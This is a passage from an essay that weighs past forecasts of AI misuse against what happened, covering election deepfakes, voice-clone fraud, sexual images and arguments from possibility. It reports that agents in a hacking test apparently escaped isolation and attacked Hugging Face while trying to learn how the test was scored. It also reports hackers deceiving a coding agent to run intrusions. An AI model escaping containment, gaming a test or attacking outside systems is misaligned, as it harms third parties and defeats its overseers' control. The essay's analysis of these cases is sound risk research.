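In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that an AI capability affects the world only when people build products with it, adopt those products and reorganise their work around them, which can take decades. They also point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or for phishing, a fraud that tricks people into revealing passwords. They would put most of the defence elsewhere, such as in email filters and web browsers. Anderljung and Hazell use the same example and agree that it is hard to stop phishing by limiting what a model can write, though they see more value in controlling access.

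Slow adoption protects less against crime than against sudden economic change. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and can't tolerate many errors, while a fraudster ignores the rules and loses little when most of his messages fail. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that defenders adopt AI too, and can find and fix flaws in their own systems first. Which side gains more depends on how quickly companies fix those flaws, and many are slow.

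AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, pose a more serious difficulty. An agent can attack a computer because that helps it complete an ordinary task. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Nobody asked them to, so this was an accident rather than misuse. But a forecaster who relies on malicious people being rare would have missed it, because such an accident doesn't require a malicious person.

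Such accidents need a separate chain, which starts with how often people run agents and the chance that an agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people run agents ten million times a year, that one run in a million leads to an attack on an outside system, and that 5 per cent of those attacks succeed. That gives an average of 0.5 harmful events a year, five times the 0.1 from malicious users in the first example. Accidents and malicious use together give a 45 per cent chance of at least one harmful event in a year, if the events are independent. They may not be independent, because copies of one model share faults and can fail together.

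Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving AI systems only the permissions they need, monitoring what they do and building in ways to stop them, as engineers do with other unreliable machines. These measures work whether or not a user is malicious. But they have to be in place every time someone runs a capable agent, including when the developer is only testing it.

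## How forecasts of AI misuse have turned out

The fairest way to judge warnings about AI misuse is to start from lists made in advance, because these include the warnings that did not come true. Two such lists are now old enough to check. Neither gives probabilities, so we cannot calculate Brier scores, but we can see which of their items have happened.

### Two lists made in advance

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by the policy researcher Miles Brundage and 25 colleagues, describes 19 ways people might use AI to cause harm: eight digital, five physical and six political. The group warned that the scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts", since some might still be impossible in five years and others might be possible but never happen. At the time they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but noted that investigators can't easily tell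 the work of AI from that of people or simple automation.

The second list came from a workshop in February 2019. University College London brought together 31 people from universities, companies, the police and government to rate crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. The results describe 20 crimes. The university announced in *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020) that the group was most worried about deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos of real people that AI has made or altered.

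Other people stated the same worries as certainties. A columnist in the Taipei Times, writing about the 2018 list, asked what would happen when the technology reached people worse than those who run the big technology companies, and added, "Because it will." The head of the US National Security Agency had said that AI in cybersecurity was a question of when, not if. In a 2017 survey at the Black Hat security conference, 62 per cent of respondents expected somebody to use AI in an attack within 12 months. None of the well-documented cases below dates from that period.

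The table shows how common the main items on both lists were at the end of 2026, with overlapping items merged. "Common" means many separate cases, "rare" means a handful of well-documented ones, and "not seen" means none outside research or war. The cases are early and have good evidence, but the first real misuse may have come earlier.

| Misuse | Year of list | Proof of concept | Early documented case | Grade |
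|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing messages tailored to the victim | 2018, 2020 | 2016: researchers automate tailored tweets with links | 2024: Microsoft and OpenAI report that state-linked hackers drafted phishing messages with language models | Common |
| Imitating a person's voice or face for fraud | 2020 | 2016: Adobe demonstrates software that imitates a voice | 2019: fraudsters imitate a chief executive and obtain €220,000 | Common |
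| Fabricated video or audio of politicians | 2018, 2020 | 2017: researchers fit video of Barack Obama's face to separate recordings of his voice | 2022: hackers publish a fake surrender by Ukraine's president | Common |
| False news and covert influence campaigns | 2018, 2020 | 2019: GPT-2 | 2024: OpenAI reports five covert campaigns that used its models | Common |
| Fake reviews | 2020 | 2017: a program writes convincing restaurant reviews | 2023: reviews on Amazon contain stock phrases from chatbots | Common |
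| State surveillance of dissent | 2018 | Already in use | 2019: Moscow police use facial recognition against a peaceful protester | Common |
| Break-ins run largely by AI | 2018, 2020 | 2016: programs attack one another in a US military research contest | 2025: the GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Rare |
| Extortion run with AI | 2018, 2020 | None known | 2025: one criminal uses an AI agent against 17 organisations | Rare |
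| Copying a model through its public interface | 2018 | 2016: researchers copy simple models | 2025: OpenAI accuses the Chinese company DeepSeek | Rare |
| Disinformation tailored to each voter | 2018 | 2024: experiments with messages fitted to personality | No clear case | Not seen |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | 2018, 2020 | 2015: researchers take over an ordinary car remotely | None | Not seen |
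| Autonomous attack drones and swarms | 2018, 2020 | 2016: the US military flies 103 small drones as a group | Only in war | Not seen |
| Large-scale sabotage of systems that AI controls | 2020 | 2013: altered images fool AI systems | None | Not seen |
| Using AI to crash a financial market | 2020 | By 2018: manipulation of simulated markets | None | Not seen |

Six of the 14 items are common, three are rare and five have not been seen. Seven rows have dates for both a proof of concept and a later case, and the median gap is six years. Anyone who expected criminals to follow researchers quickly would usually have been too early, although some of the gap may be due to earlier misuse that nobody noticed.

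A proof of concept is also a poor predictor of whether criminals will use a technique. *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (2019) argued that AI crime was feasible, citing two kinds of published experiment, one on automated fraud against social media users and the other on manipulating simulated markets. Such fraud is now common, but nobody has documented a market crash caused by that kind of manipulation.

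The workshop's ranking didn't separate the two groups well either. Three of the six crimes it ranked most worrying are common (impersonation, tailored phishing and false news), but two have not been seen. Of the six it ranked least worrying, fake reviews and gaming recommendation algorithms are common. It ranked forgery of art and music last, but in 2024 American prosecutors charged a man with collecting more than $10 million in royalties by having automated accounts play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. However, the participants were rating how serious each crime would be, which depended only partly on its likelihood.

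Some of the most important misuses were on neither list. Both lists omit sexual images and videos made without consent, although such videos were already circulating on Reddit in 2017. They also omit biological attacks, even though AI companies now take some of their strictest precautions against them. Neither list includes North Korean workers using AI to get and keep remote jobs at American companies, which Anthropic reported in 2025 that they had done with its models. Brundage and his colleagues did write that people would invent malicious uses they had not foreseen.

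### GPT-2: a warning about the wrong model

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI at first published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam and phishing. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

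OpenAI and outside researchers looked for misuse in the meantime. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed, as a proof of concept, that extremists could train the model to write propaganda for their ideology. When OpenAI published the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The best-known incident that year was the Harvard student's batch of comments to a public consultation in Idaho, which he reported himself.

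No wave of machine-written disinformation reached the American election of 2020, more likely because GPT-2 wasn't good enough than because OpenAI released it in stages. Its text tended to wander off the subject, running it took some technical skill, and a person could write a better false story in half an hour. Anyone had been able to download the full model and run it without any filter since November 2019, and two young computer scientists had built and published their own version of it that August.

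OpenAI was therefore wrong about GPT-2, though right about language models in general. Within about five years, all the uses it named had become common, with much better models that anyone could use through a web page. The precaution did little harm, since researchers waited nine months for the full model. But a false alarm about one model can make people slower to believe the next warning, and critics still cite GPT-2 as a standard example of exaggerated fear.

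### Elections in 2024 and 2026

More than two billion people could vote in national elections in 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk and said AI was amplifying the risk. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), the American presidential election was supposed to be the "first AI election".

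In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan checked the warnings against *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for instance, openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that hiring an actor or a video editor to make the same content without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Fact-checkers also found far more "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, which were seven times as common in the United States as content made with AI.

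The number of items matters as well as the cost of each, because AI could let a campaign make ten thousand instead of ten. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that AI does not make it cheaper to get people to see them. They also argue that false stories mostly reach people who already agree with them, so extra stories would compete for the same audience. They acknowledge that this argument fits close, polarised elections best.

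In May 2024, researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute reported signs of AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections (17 per cent) since January 2023, according to TechInformed. They later found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the French and European elections combined, Europarabct reports. The American campaign had "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes", according to a passage quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. The lead researcher, Sam Stockwell, said there was a lack of evidence that AI had changed any result, but he warned against complacency (National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute urges action after widespread election disinformation campaigns*).

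The lack of evidence that AI misuse affected election results does not show that it had no effect. Opinion polls commonly miss the result by two or three percentage points, so researchers could not have detected an effect of half a point, which is enough to decide a close race. The counts do rule out the flood of misuse that many people had predicted.

The most famous case shows how easy such misuse was. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The street magician who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The political consultant behind the call was fined $6 million, though a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. PolitiFact notes that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it, whereas someone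 reasoning only from what was possible would have expected thousands of copies.

The expected surge in AI political content came two years later, in the 2026 American midterms, and took a different form. By 11 October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, had found 220 midterm advertisements made at least partly with AI, and only 27 per cent of them disclosed it. NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026) describes one that showed a Muslim candidate for the Senate laughing over a board game with cards reading "Death to America". Spending on such advertisements reached at least $187 million by the end of the campaign, compared with less than $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Two weeks before the vote, Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, treated the old warning as fulfilled.

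AI-generated political advertisements seem to have had little effect on voters. Analysts who spoke to NPR after the election saw little sign that the advertisements had moved anyone, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Many were openly absurd and not meant to pass for real footage, like one that put a Senate candidate inside a Trojan horse. More than 90 per cent of the money spent on them supported Republicans, many of whom lost, but this is weak evidence that the advertisements failed, since candidates lose for many reasons. In Texas, the Republican Ken Paxton won his primary after supporters ran an AI advertisement against his opponent, then lost the general election after running several more. Measuring the effect properly would require showing the advertisements to randomly chosen voters and withholding them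 from others.

Covert campaigns have also continued. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a specialist who said legitimate outlets had published some of this material. So forecasters were right that people would use AI to make political falsehoods, but they expected large volumes too soon and, on the evidence so far, were wrong that it would decide elections.

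### Sexual images and cloned voices

The most widespread harm from deepfakes fell on women and girls, while officials worried about elections. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96 per cent were pornographic, nearly all of women who had not consented. Making one then took many pictures of the victim and some technical skill. Within a few years, apps needed only a single photograph, and schools in many countries were dealing with pupils who had used them on classmates.

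The scale grew further when a general chatbot offered the same ability. Around the start of 2026, users of X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The company then restricted the feature. An American law enacted in May 2025 had already made it a crime to publish such images. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint.

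The 2019 workshop could have anticipated this but would probably have ranked it low. It rated AI-assisted stalking as one of the least serious crimes, reasoning that stalking focuses on a single victim and can't operate at scale. The workshop overlooked how many people might each harm one victim. If one in a thousand of an app's 100 million users makes a single such image, each of a different person, there are 100,000 victims.

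Participants in the same workshop were right about fraud with cloned voices. They imagined criminals calling elderly parents in their children's voices and phoning companies to ask for access. A month after the meeting, the head of a British energy company transferred €220,000 to fraudsters, believing he was talking to his boss at the German parent company. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video conference in which everyone else was fake.

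Scam calls to families using cloned voices have become common, but they are hard to count. In a 2023 survey of about 7,000 people in seven countries by the security company McAfee, one in ten said someone had tried this on them. That figure may be too high, because McAfee sells fraud protection and a frightened person on a bad line can't reliably tell a cloned voice from an actor's. But even if only a tenth of those reports were correct, one adult in a hundred would have been targeted.

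### Break-ins run by AI

Brundage and his colleagues expected AI to choose hacking targets, avoid detection and respond creatively to defenders, but they thought it might be a long time before it did these things better than people. In November 2025 Anthropic reported the first large case of AI being used this way. A group it called GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be working for the Chinese state, had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. The hackers deceived the model about the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

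Outside experts questioned parts of this account. Anthropic published few technical details that other defenders could use to check it, and had an interest in showing how capable its model was and how well the company caught abuse. The report also described serious weaknesses in the model, which sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results.

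Criminals without state backing had already done something similar. In August 2025 Anthropic described one person who had used its agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to work out how much ransom to demand. In February 2026 Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking attacker of limited skill had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in about five weeks. This attacker relied on weak passwords and tended to give up on properly defended targets. These cases fit the 2018 prediction that AI would let more people carry out familiar attacks at a higher rate.

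The largest surprise was an attack that involved no criminal. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking ability. METR investigated and reported the next month that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

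A list of malicious uses leaves out such accidents by design. The 2018 paper did mention flaws in the goals that designers give to autonomous systems, but as weaknesses for attackers to exploit. If the Hugging Face attack counted as misuse, it would be one of the most striking confirmations of the paper's forecasts. It is better evidence that sorting risks in advance into malicious use and accident can hide a danger that combines the methods of malicious use with the causes of an accident.

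### The biological attack that has not happened

In July 2023, Dario Amodei told a US Senate committee that without safeguards, AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks within two to three years. That period ended in July 2026. There is no public record of a biological attack that AI made possible, or of anyone coming close to one.

Amodei's warning was mainly about capability, on which official assessments are divided. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, backed by more than 30 governments, noted that several developers had taken precautions in 2025 and said it was hard to judge whether practical obstacles still held attackers back. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached the company's threshold for novel biological or chemical weapons.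 The only large laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from AI, though it used models from mid-2025.

The absence of attacks is weak evidence about how likely they are. If the chance of one had risen to 1 per cent a year, near the estimate in Righetti's model for a world with much more capable AI, there would still be a 97 per cent chance of seeing none in three years. The record is only strong enough to reject a forecast that such attacks would soon be frequent.

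People have used chatbots to prepare more ordinary attacks. The American soldier who blew up a Tesla truck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives, according to the police. He had military training and could have found the information elsewhere, so it isn't clear that the chatbot made any difference.

### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

Like Kennedy's warning about nuclear states, a warning about AI misuse can prove false because people acted on it. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of some misuse at 60 per cent without safeguards and 10 per cent with them. If the safeguards come into force and the misuse doesn't happen, the outcome tests only the second figure. Critics who count it against the 60 per cent figure are mistaken, because that figure assumed there would be no safeguards.

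Safeguards seem to have mattered little for political text. The best evidence comes from cases where they were missing. When Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023, several news outlets reported fears of a flood of misinformation. Anyone could run the model unfiltered, but Kapoor and Narayanan know of no evidence that it led to large-scale persuasion of voters. Late in the 2024 campaign, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering questions about the election. Their rival Perplexity did not, and no disaster followed.

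For sexual images, however, safeguards had been holding back existing demand. Other leading chatbots had mostly refused to make them, and when Grok did not, people made millions within days. Punishment may have similarly held back political calls that use cloned voices. The New Hampshire case ended in a very large fine, but a single case can't settle whether the fine deterred anyone.

Forecasts of biological misuse are harder to judge. Developers have filtered their models since 2025, and open-weight models without such filters have followed a few months behind. No attack has come from those models either. But so few people attempt biological attacks that there would probably have been none whether or not the filters were useful.

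### Misuse that nobody detected

The documented cases are a minimum. The Wesleyan Media Project called its own tally of AI advertisements almost certainly an undercount, because it is hard to establish how somebody made a video. Anthropic could describe GTG-1002 because the hackers used its service. If a group ran an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer would have a record of the activity, and the victim would see the break-in but not the AI's role in it.

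Ecologists estimate how many animals they have missed by comparing two samples, and the same method works for databases. If two lists are independent samples of the same events, the share of the second list that also appears on the first indicates how complete the first is. The estimated total is the product of the two lengths divided by the number of shared entries. *Wired* listed 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections, and the German Marshall Fund listed 133 deepfakes. The estimated total would be about 173 (78 × 133 / 60) if 60 cases appeared on both lists, and about 519 if only 20 did.

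The lists don't quite meet the method's conditions. The German Marshall Fund started collecting cases earlier, in September 2023, and both lists depend on what journalists noticed. Cases that attract attention are likely to be on both lists and obscure ones on neither, so the method would underestimate the total. Even several times 500 cases would be few for a year in which billions of people could vote, but this kind of count leaves out private messages.

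Some reports of AI use are also wrong or lack public proof. Kapoor and Narayanan found that one video in the *Wired* database featured a hired actor and involved no AI. In the 2019 energy company case, the insurer said that the fraudsters had used AI, but nobody published a recording that would prove it.

Gaps in the record of AI misuse matter more for some kinds of misuse than for others. Successful spies and propagandists try to remain unnoticed, so their share of the record is probably far too small. A weapon that killed thousands of people would be noticed, though investigators might never learn whether AI had helped to make it.

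### What counts as a hit?

Several grades in the table would change under a different reading of the forecast. For example, the 2018 list describes copying an AI system by questioning it and inferring its parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its models and train their own on the answers. Training on answers copies a model's behaviour, not its parameters, so the forecast would be unfulfilled on a strict reading, while the misuse would count as common on a generous one.

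The grade for autonomous drones also depends on who counts as a malicious user. Armies have used drones that find their own way to a target, so someone who includes states, as the 2018 paper did for surveillance, could grade this item as common. Someone interested in terrorism would say that it hasn't happened. In the *Wired* database, four of the 78 cases were financial scams that used a politician's face. Without them, 35 of 74 political cases were deceptive, slightly less than half.

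The widest gap is between forecasts of how AI would be used and forecasts of what effect that use would have. The forecast that AI would flood elections with fabricated video was wrong for 2024 but is a fair description of the United States in 2026. There is no good evidence from either year that AI has swung elections. People who predicted that it would can easily cite the spread of fabricated video as support, and their critics can cite the lack of evidence about election results to dismiss the forecast about video.

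### Why some misuses spread

Common misuses tend to be cheap, easy to repeat and safe to fail at. If a fraudulent call costs $1 to make and a successful one brings in $2,000, the fraud is profitable if more than one call in 2,000 succeeds. Someone who fails at a biological attack, by contrast, has lost months of work and may be ill or in prison.

Criminals compare AI with what they could do without it, so low cost alone doesn't lead them to use it. The workshop rated attacks with driverless vehicles as highly achievable, but a terrorist can drive an ordinary van without having to override a driverless vehicle's safety systems. Likewise, a campaign that wants to mislead voters can edit a real video for almost nothing. AI made a much larger difference to fake sexual images, which used to take a skilled editor hours and now take anyone seconds. It also changed political advertising. IBTimes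 UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) cites an advertising producer who said that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate. Campaigns already wanted attack advertisements, and they bought many more once the price fell.

Demand that existed before AI is probably the best single clue to which predicted misuses occur. Fraud, pornography, fake reviews, propaganda and police surveillance were all widespread in 2018. Nobody had an established business in sabotaging driverless cars or sending small robots through letterboxes to steal keys, which was another of the workshop's ideas. The motive need not be profit, since most people who make sexual images of a classmate earn nothing, and governments pay for surveillance out of taxes.

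Reputation and law also restrain people who work in public, though anonymous fraudsters have no reputation to protect. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, because deceptive attacks could get them sued and damage their reputations. This may be why so many advertisements in 2026 looked like cartoons.

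By these standards, break-ins run by AI are the misuse most likely to go from rare to common. They are profitable and easy to repeat, attackers lose little when they fail, and thousands of criminals already make a living from them. Until recently the obstacle was skill, which the models of 2026 increasingly supply. Disinformation tailored to individual voters costs less than before and has willing buyers, but it has not yet been shown to work better than ordinary advertising.

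### Forecasts that are still open

The 2028 presidential election will test two predictions by Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist. He told KPBS that by 2028 viewers will be unable to tell AI advertisements from filmed ones, and he expects campaigns to target individuals with AI advertisements based on their online behaviour. Researchers can check the first prediction by showing people both kinds of advertisement and asking which are AI. If the second comes true, it will also fulfil a forecast from the 2018 list that has not yet come true.

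*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger claims from 272 AI experts questioned in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and may change their minds. The experts rated 24 risks for the five years to late 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

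On average, the experts gave a 21 per cent chance that cyberattacks and weapons involving AI would cause a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as before, and 12 per cent if they took practical and affordable precautions. Spread evenly over five years, the first figure is a chance of about 4.6 per cent each year. The figure for false information was 12.8 per cent, but that category includes falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently, so it isn't a forecast of misuse.

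The experts' average estimate was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. If these 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation, because the catastrophes are probably correlated and the experts did not estimate the chance of at least one. A single war or powerful model could cause several of them. If the risks overlapped as much as possible, the combined chance could be as low as 21.5 per cent, the highest figure for any single risk.

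Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. Much of the difference comes from the definition, since one tournament counted only events that killed some 800 million people. A loss of $100 billion is a much lower threshold. A very bad computer worm might cause that much damage without killing anyone. The loss could also come from a war fought with autonomous weapons, with no terrorist or criminal involved. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median estimate of 0.3 per cent for 2028, but their question was far narrower and covered only human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths.

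By the end of 2026, no event had clearly met the experts' definition of a catastrophe. This is very weak evidence against their forecast, because a risk of 4.6 per cent a year leaves a 95 per cent chance of no catastrophe in the first year. Scoring the forecast in 2030 will also be difficult, because judges will have to decide how much of a loss was due to AI and whether damage to democracy was comparable to a million deaths. The 12 per cent forecast applies only if governments and companies take precautions, and the experts were not told which ones.

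## How arguing from possibility overstates or understates risk

Governments and companies have to decide which dangers to act on before they can see, in 2030, whether those experts were right. Often they know only that something could happen. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005) calls a case for or against an action a mere possibility argument if it rests only on what the action could lead to. The paper is about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Critics feared machines that would copy themselves and replace the human race, and supporters hoped for devices that would clear blocked arteries, but nobody could put a meaningful probability on either outcome.

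| | Negative form | Positive form |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about the world | A can lead to B | A can lead to B |
| Claim about value | B should not happen | B should happen |
| Conclusion | So A should not happen | So A should happen |
| AI example | This model could help someone black out a city, so do not release it | This model could help someone cure malaria, so release it |

Both AI examples could be about the same model, so at least one of the arguments must fail to settle the matter.

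Sometimes a speaker can replace the possibility with a probability. In one of Hansson's examples, a smoker hears that cigarettes can kill him and answers that, according to the newspapers, eggs and milk can too. The reply is that about half of all smokers die early because of smoking. Without such a figure, people can make any number of arguments from possibility. Almost any action could start a conflict that ends in war, but so could doing nothing, and a possibility that applies equally to every option gives no reason to choose one over another.

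People who consider only the possibilities that somebody has already mentioned can therefore be badly mistaken. Hansson adds in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* that the selection of possibilities is especially likely to be biased when one side of a dispute has more money or passion than the other.

The mere possibility of harm is sometimes enough reason to avoid an action. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should obviously put it down, because he gives up almost nothing by doing so. If he can expect to live another 40 years, or about 21 million minutes, even a one-in-a-million chance that the pistol is loaded would shorten his life by 21 minutes on average, which is a large loss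 for a moment of fun.

Hansson contrasts this with a proposal to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a particular organ, because the devices could prove toxic after years of use. Stopping the research would also mean giving up possible cures. Most decisions about AI resemble this case more than the pistol case.

### Testing an argument for withholding a model

Hansson proposes two tests. The test of alternative effects is whether the same action could have an opposite effect that is no less plausible and at least as important. For example, flying robots the size of insects could carry out attacks, but they could also gather intelligence, which might make war less likely. The test of alternative causes is whether an equally bad outcome is just as plausible without the action. Critics said that nanotechnology could widen the gap between rich and poor, but the same is true of almost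 any useful new technology, including those that would get nanotechnology's funding instead.

Suppose an AI company wants to withhold a model because it could help criminals break into hospital computers. Under the test of alternative effects, the company also has to consider that the model could help software makers find and repair the flaws those criminals would exploit. That effect is at least as plausible, since researchers have already used GPT-6 Cyber to find dozens of unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. The argument for withholding the model therefore fails as it stands. But Hansson points out that when the two effects are equally important, the test only cancels the original argument, so it doesn't show that the company should release the model.

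The company can fix its argument by giving a reason to expect attackers to gain more than defenders. For example, an attacker can use a flaw on the day the model finds it, while a software maker has to write a patch and wait for thousands of hospitals to install it. Evidence about how long patching takes could support or refute this claim, so the argument would no longer rest on possibility alone.

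Under the test of alternative causes, the company must ask whether criminals would get the same help elsewhere. If open-weight models are four months behind, as Epoch AI estimated in 2026, withholding the model may only delay the attacks by four months. The value of that delay depends on how defenders use it. Suppose the model can find 1,000 flaws, and software makers with early access can get 150 of them repaired everywhere each month. After four months, 400 flaws remain. If the company also withholds the model from software makers, all 1,000 could remain. The best choice may therefore be to give defenders the model first, an option missing from both original arguments. OpenAI chose a similar middle course when it restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities without withholding the whole model.

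A weakness of the tests is that Hansson allows one possibility to cancel another when nobody can tell which is more plausible. Someone could use this rule to dismiss a real danger by inventing a benefit that nobody has studied. The tests therefore work best as a first filter, before anyone has gathered evidence about how likely each effect is.

In 2011 Hansson made the tests part of a procedure with five steps:

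1. Look for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Evaluate them scientifically, which may make some more specific and refute others.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are by asking whether they are new, whether their effects have limits in space and time, and whether they interfere with complex systems.
5. Imagine looking back on the decision after each possible outcome, and choose a course of action that would still be defensible.

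Scientific evaluation can end a scare quickly. In 1969 some people feared that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, would turn all the water on Earth into more of itself. Chemists soon showed that it did not exist. Evaluation can also give good reason to dismiss a risk that nobody can completely rule out. Researchers have found no difference in autism rates between people vaccinated against measles, mumps and rubella and unvaccinated people, and nobody has found a plausible way in which the vaccine could cause autism. Still, nobody can prove that it has never contributed to autism in any child. Hansson notes that it is just as possible, in the sense that nobody can disprove it, that the vaccine protects against autism.

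The last step reflects how people judge decisions after an accident. Hansson observes that a company responsible for an accident seldom defends it as an acceptable result of a policy that was beneficial on average. It usually admits that it should have done more, or blames someone else. The AI company should therefore imagine explaining an attack that its model made possible, and also an attack that hospitals could have prevented if the company had not withheld the model.

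### When "if" becomes "when"

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, describes how an argument from possibility can go unnoticed in a single sentence that opens with something that might happen and ends with a consequence that needs attention now, as if the event were certain. For example, it is reasonable to say that if we could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. Nordmann objects to the shortened version, in which anyone who doubts today's research on ageing is already complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

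The phrase "if present trends continue" can have the same effect. In 2002, paralysed patients could send 2 bits of information a minute to a computer through electrodes in the brain. Four years later they could send 40 bits, or about five letters. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, the speed of natural speech might be possible by 2020. But adding 38 bits a minute every four years would give only about 22 letters a minute in 2020, while twentyfold growth every four years would give about 180,000. The trend alone is not enough to tell which to expect.

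Nordmann doubted that any existing trend led from controlling a device by concentration to communicating thoughts at the speed of speech. In 2023 a team at Stanford reported that a paralysed woman had produced 62 words a minute through brain implants, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The implants decoded her attempts to move her mouth, not her thoughts, so Nordmann was right to distinguish controlling a device from communicating thoughts, but the workshop's hope was less far-fetched than he made it seem.

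Nordmann's criticism of Bostrom has aged similarly. Bostrom had written that anyone who imagines 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann wanted people to look at actual research, and accused Bostrom of treating a lack of certainty as sufficient reason to take AI seriously and of asking sceptics to prove their case. His objection to the reasoning is good, but Bostrom's conclusion now looks sensible, since the AI researchers in the large survey described earlier gave about even odds of human-level AI by 2050.

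Nordmann also thinks that ethical concern is a scarce resource and that debates about incredible futures waste it. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) give the example of ethicists who worried about machines that read thoughts but mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease that can also alter moods and even personalities.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that a ban on speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance. She argued that ethicists should put their effort where it will do the most good, and that some very unlikely events would be so bad that they are worth preparing for. Hansson quotes her example of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that opponents tried to stop in court because of an extremely small chance that it would destroy the Earth.

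Nordmann and Rip replied that time spent on remote dangers can't be spent on present ones. Roache could accept this, since her standard requires comparing the two. Their disagreement is therefore largely about how likely and how harmful particular dangers are. Roache's argument justified an inquiry into the collider, but would not have justified cancelling the machine. A short inquiry was enough, because particles with the same or higher energies constantly hit the Earth from space without destroying it.

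Seth Lazar, also a philosopher, defends a more limited kind of speculation in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He recommends staying within a "technological horizon", the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now about AI and the society that will use it. Within it, he asks which features of plausible extensions of today's systems would make particular harms or benefits more likely. For example, AI agents will enter an economy dominated by a few large platforms, so he expects them to tend to concentrate power. He doesn't predict that power will become more concentrated, because other forces may counteract that tendency. This largely answers Nordmann, because Lazar doesn't treat the "if" as a certainty.

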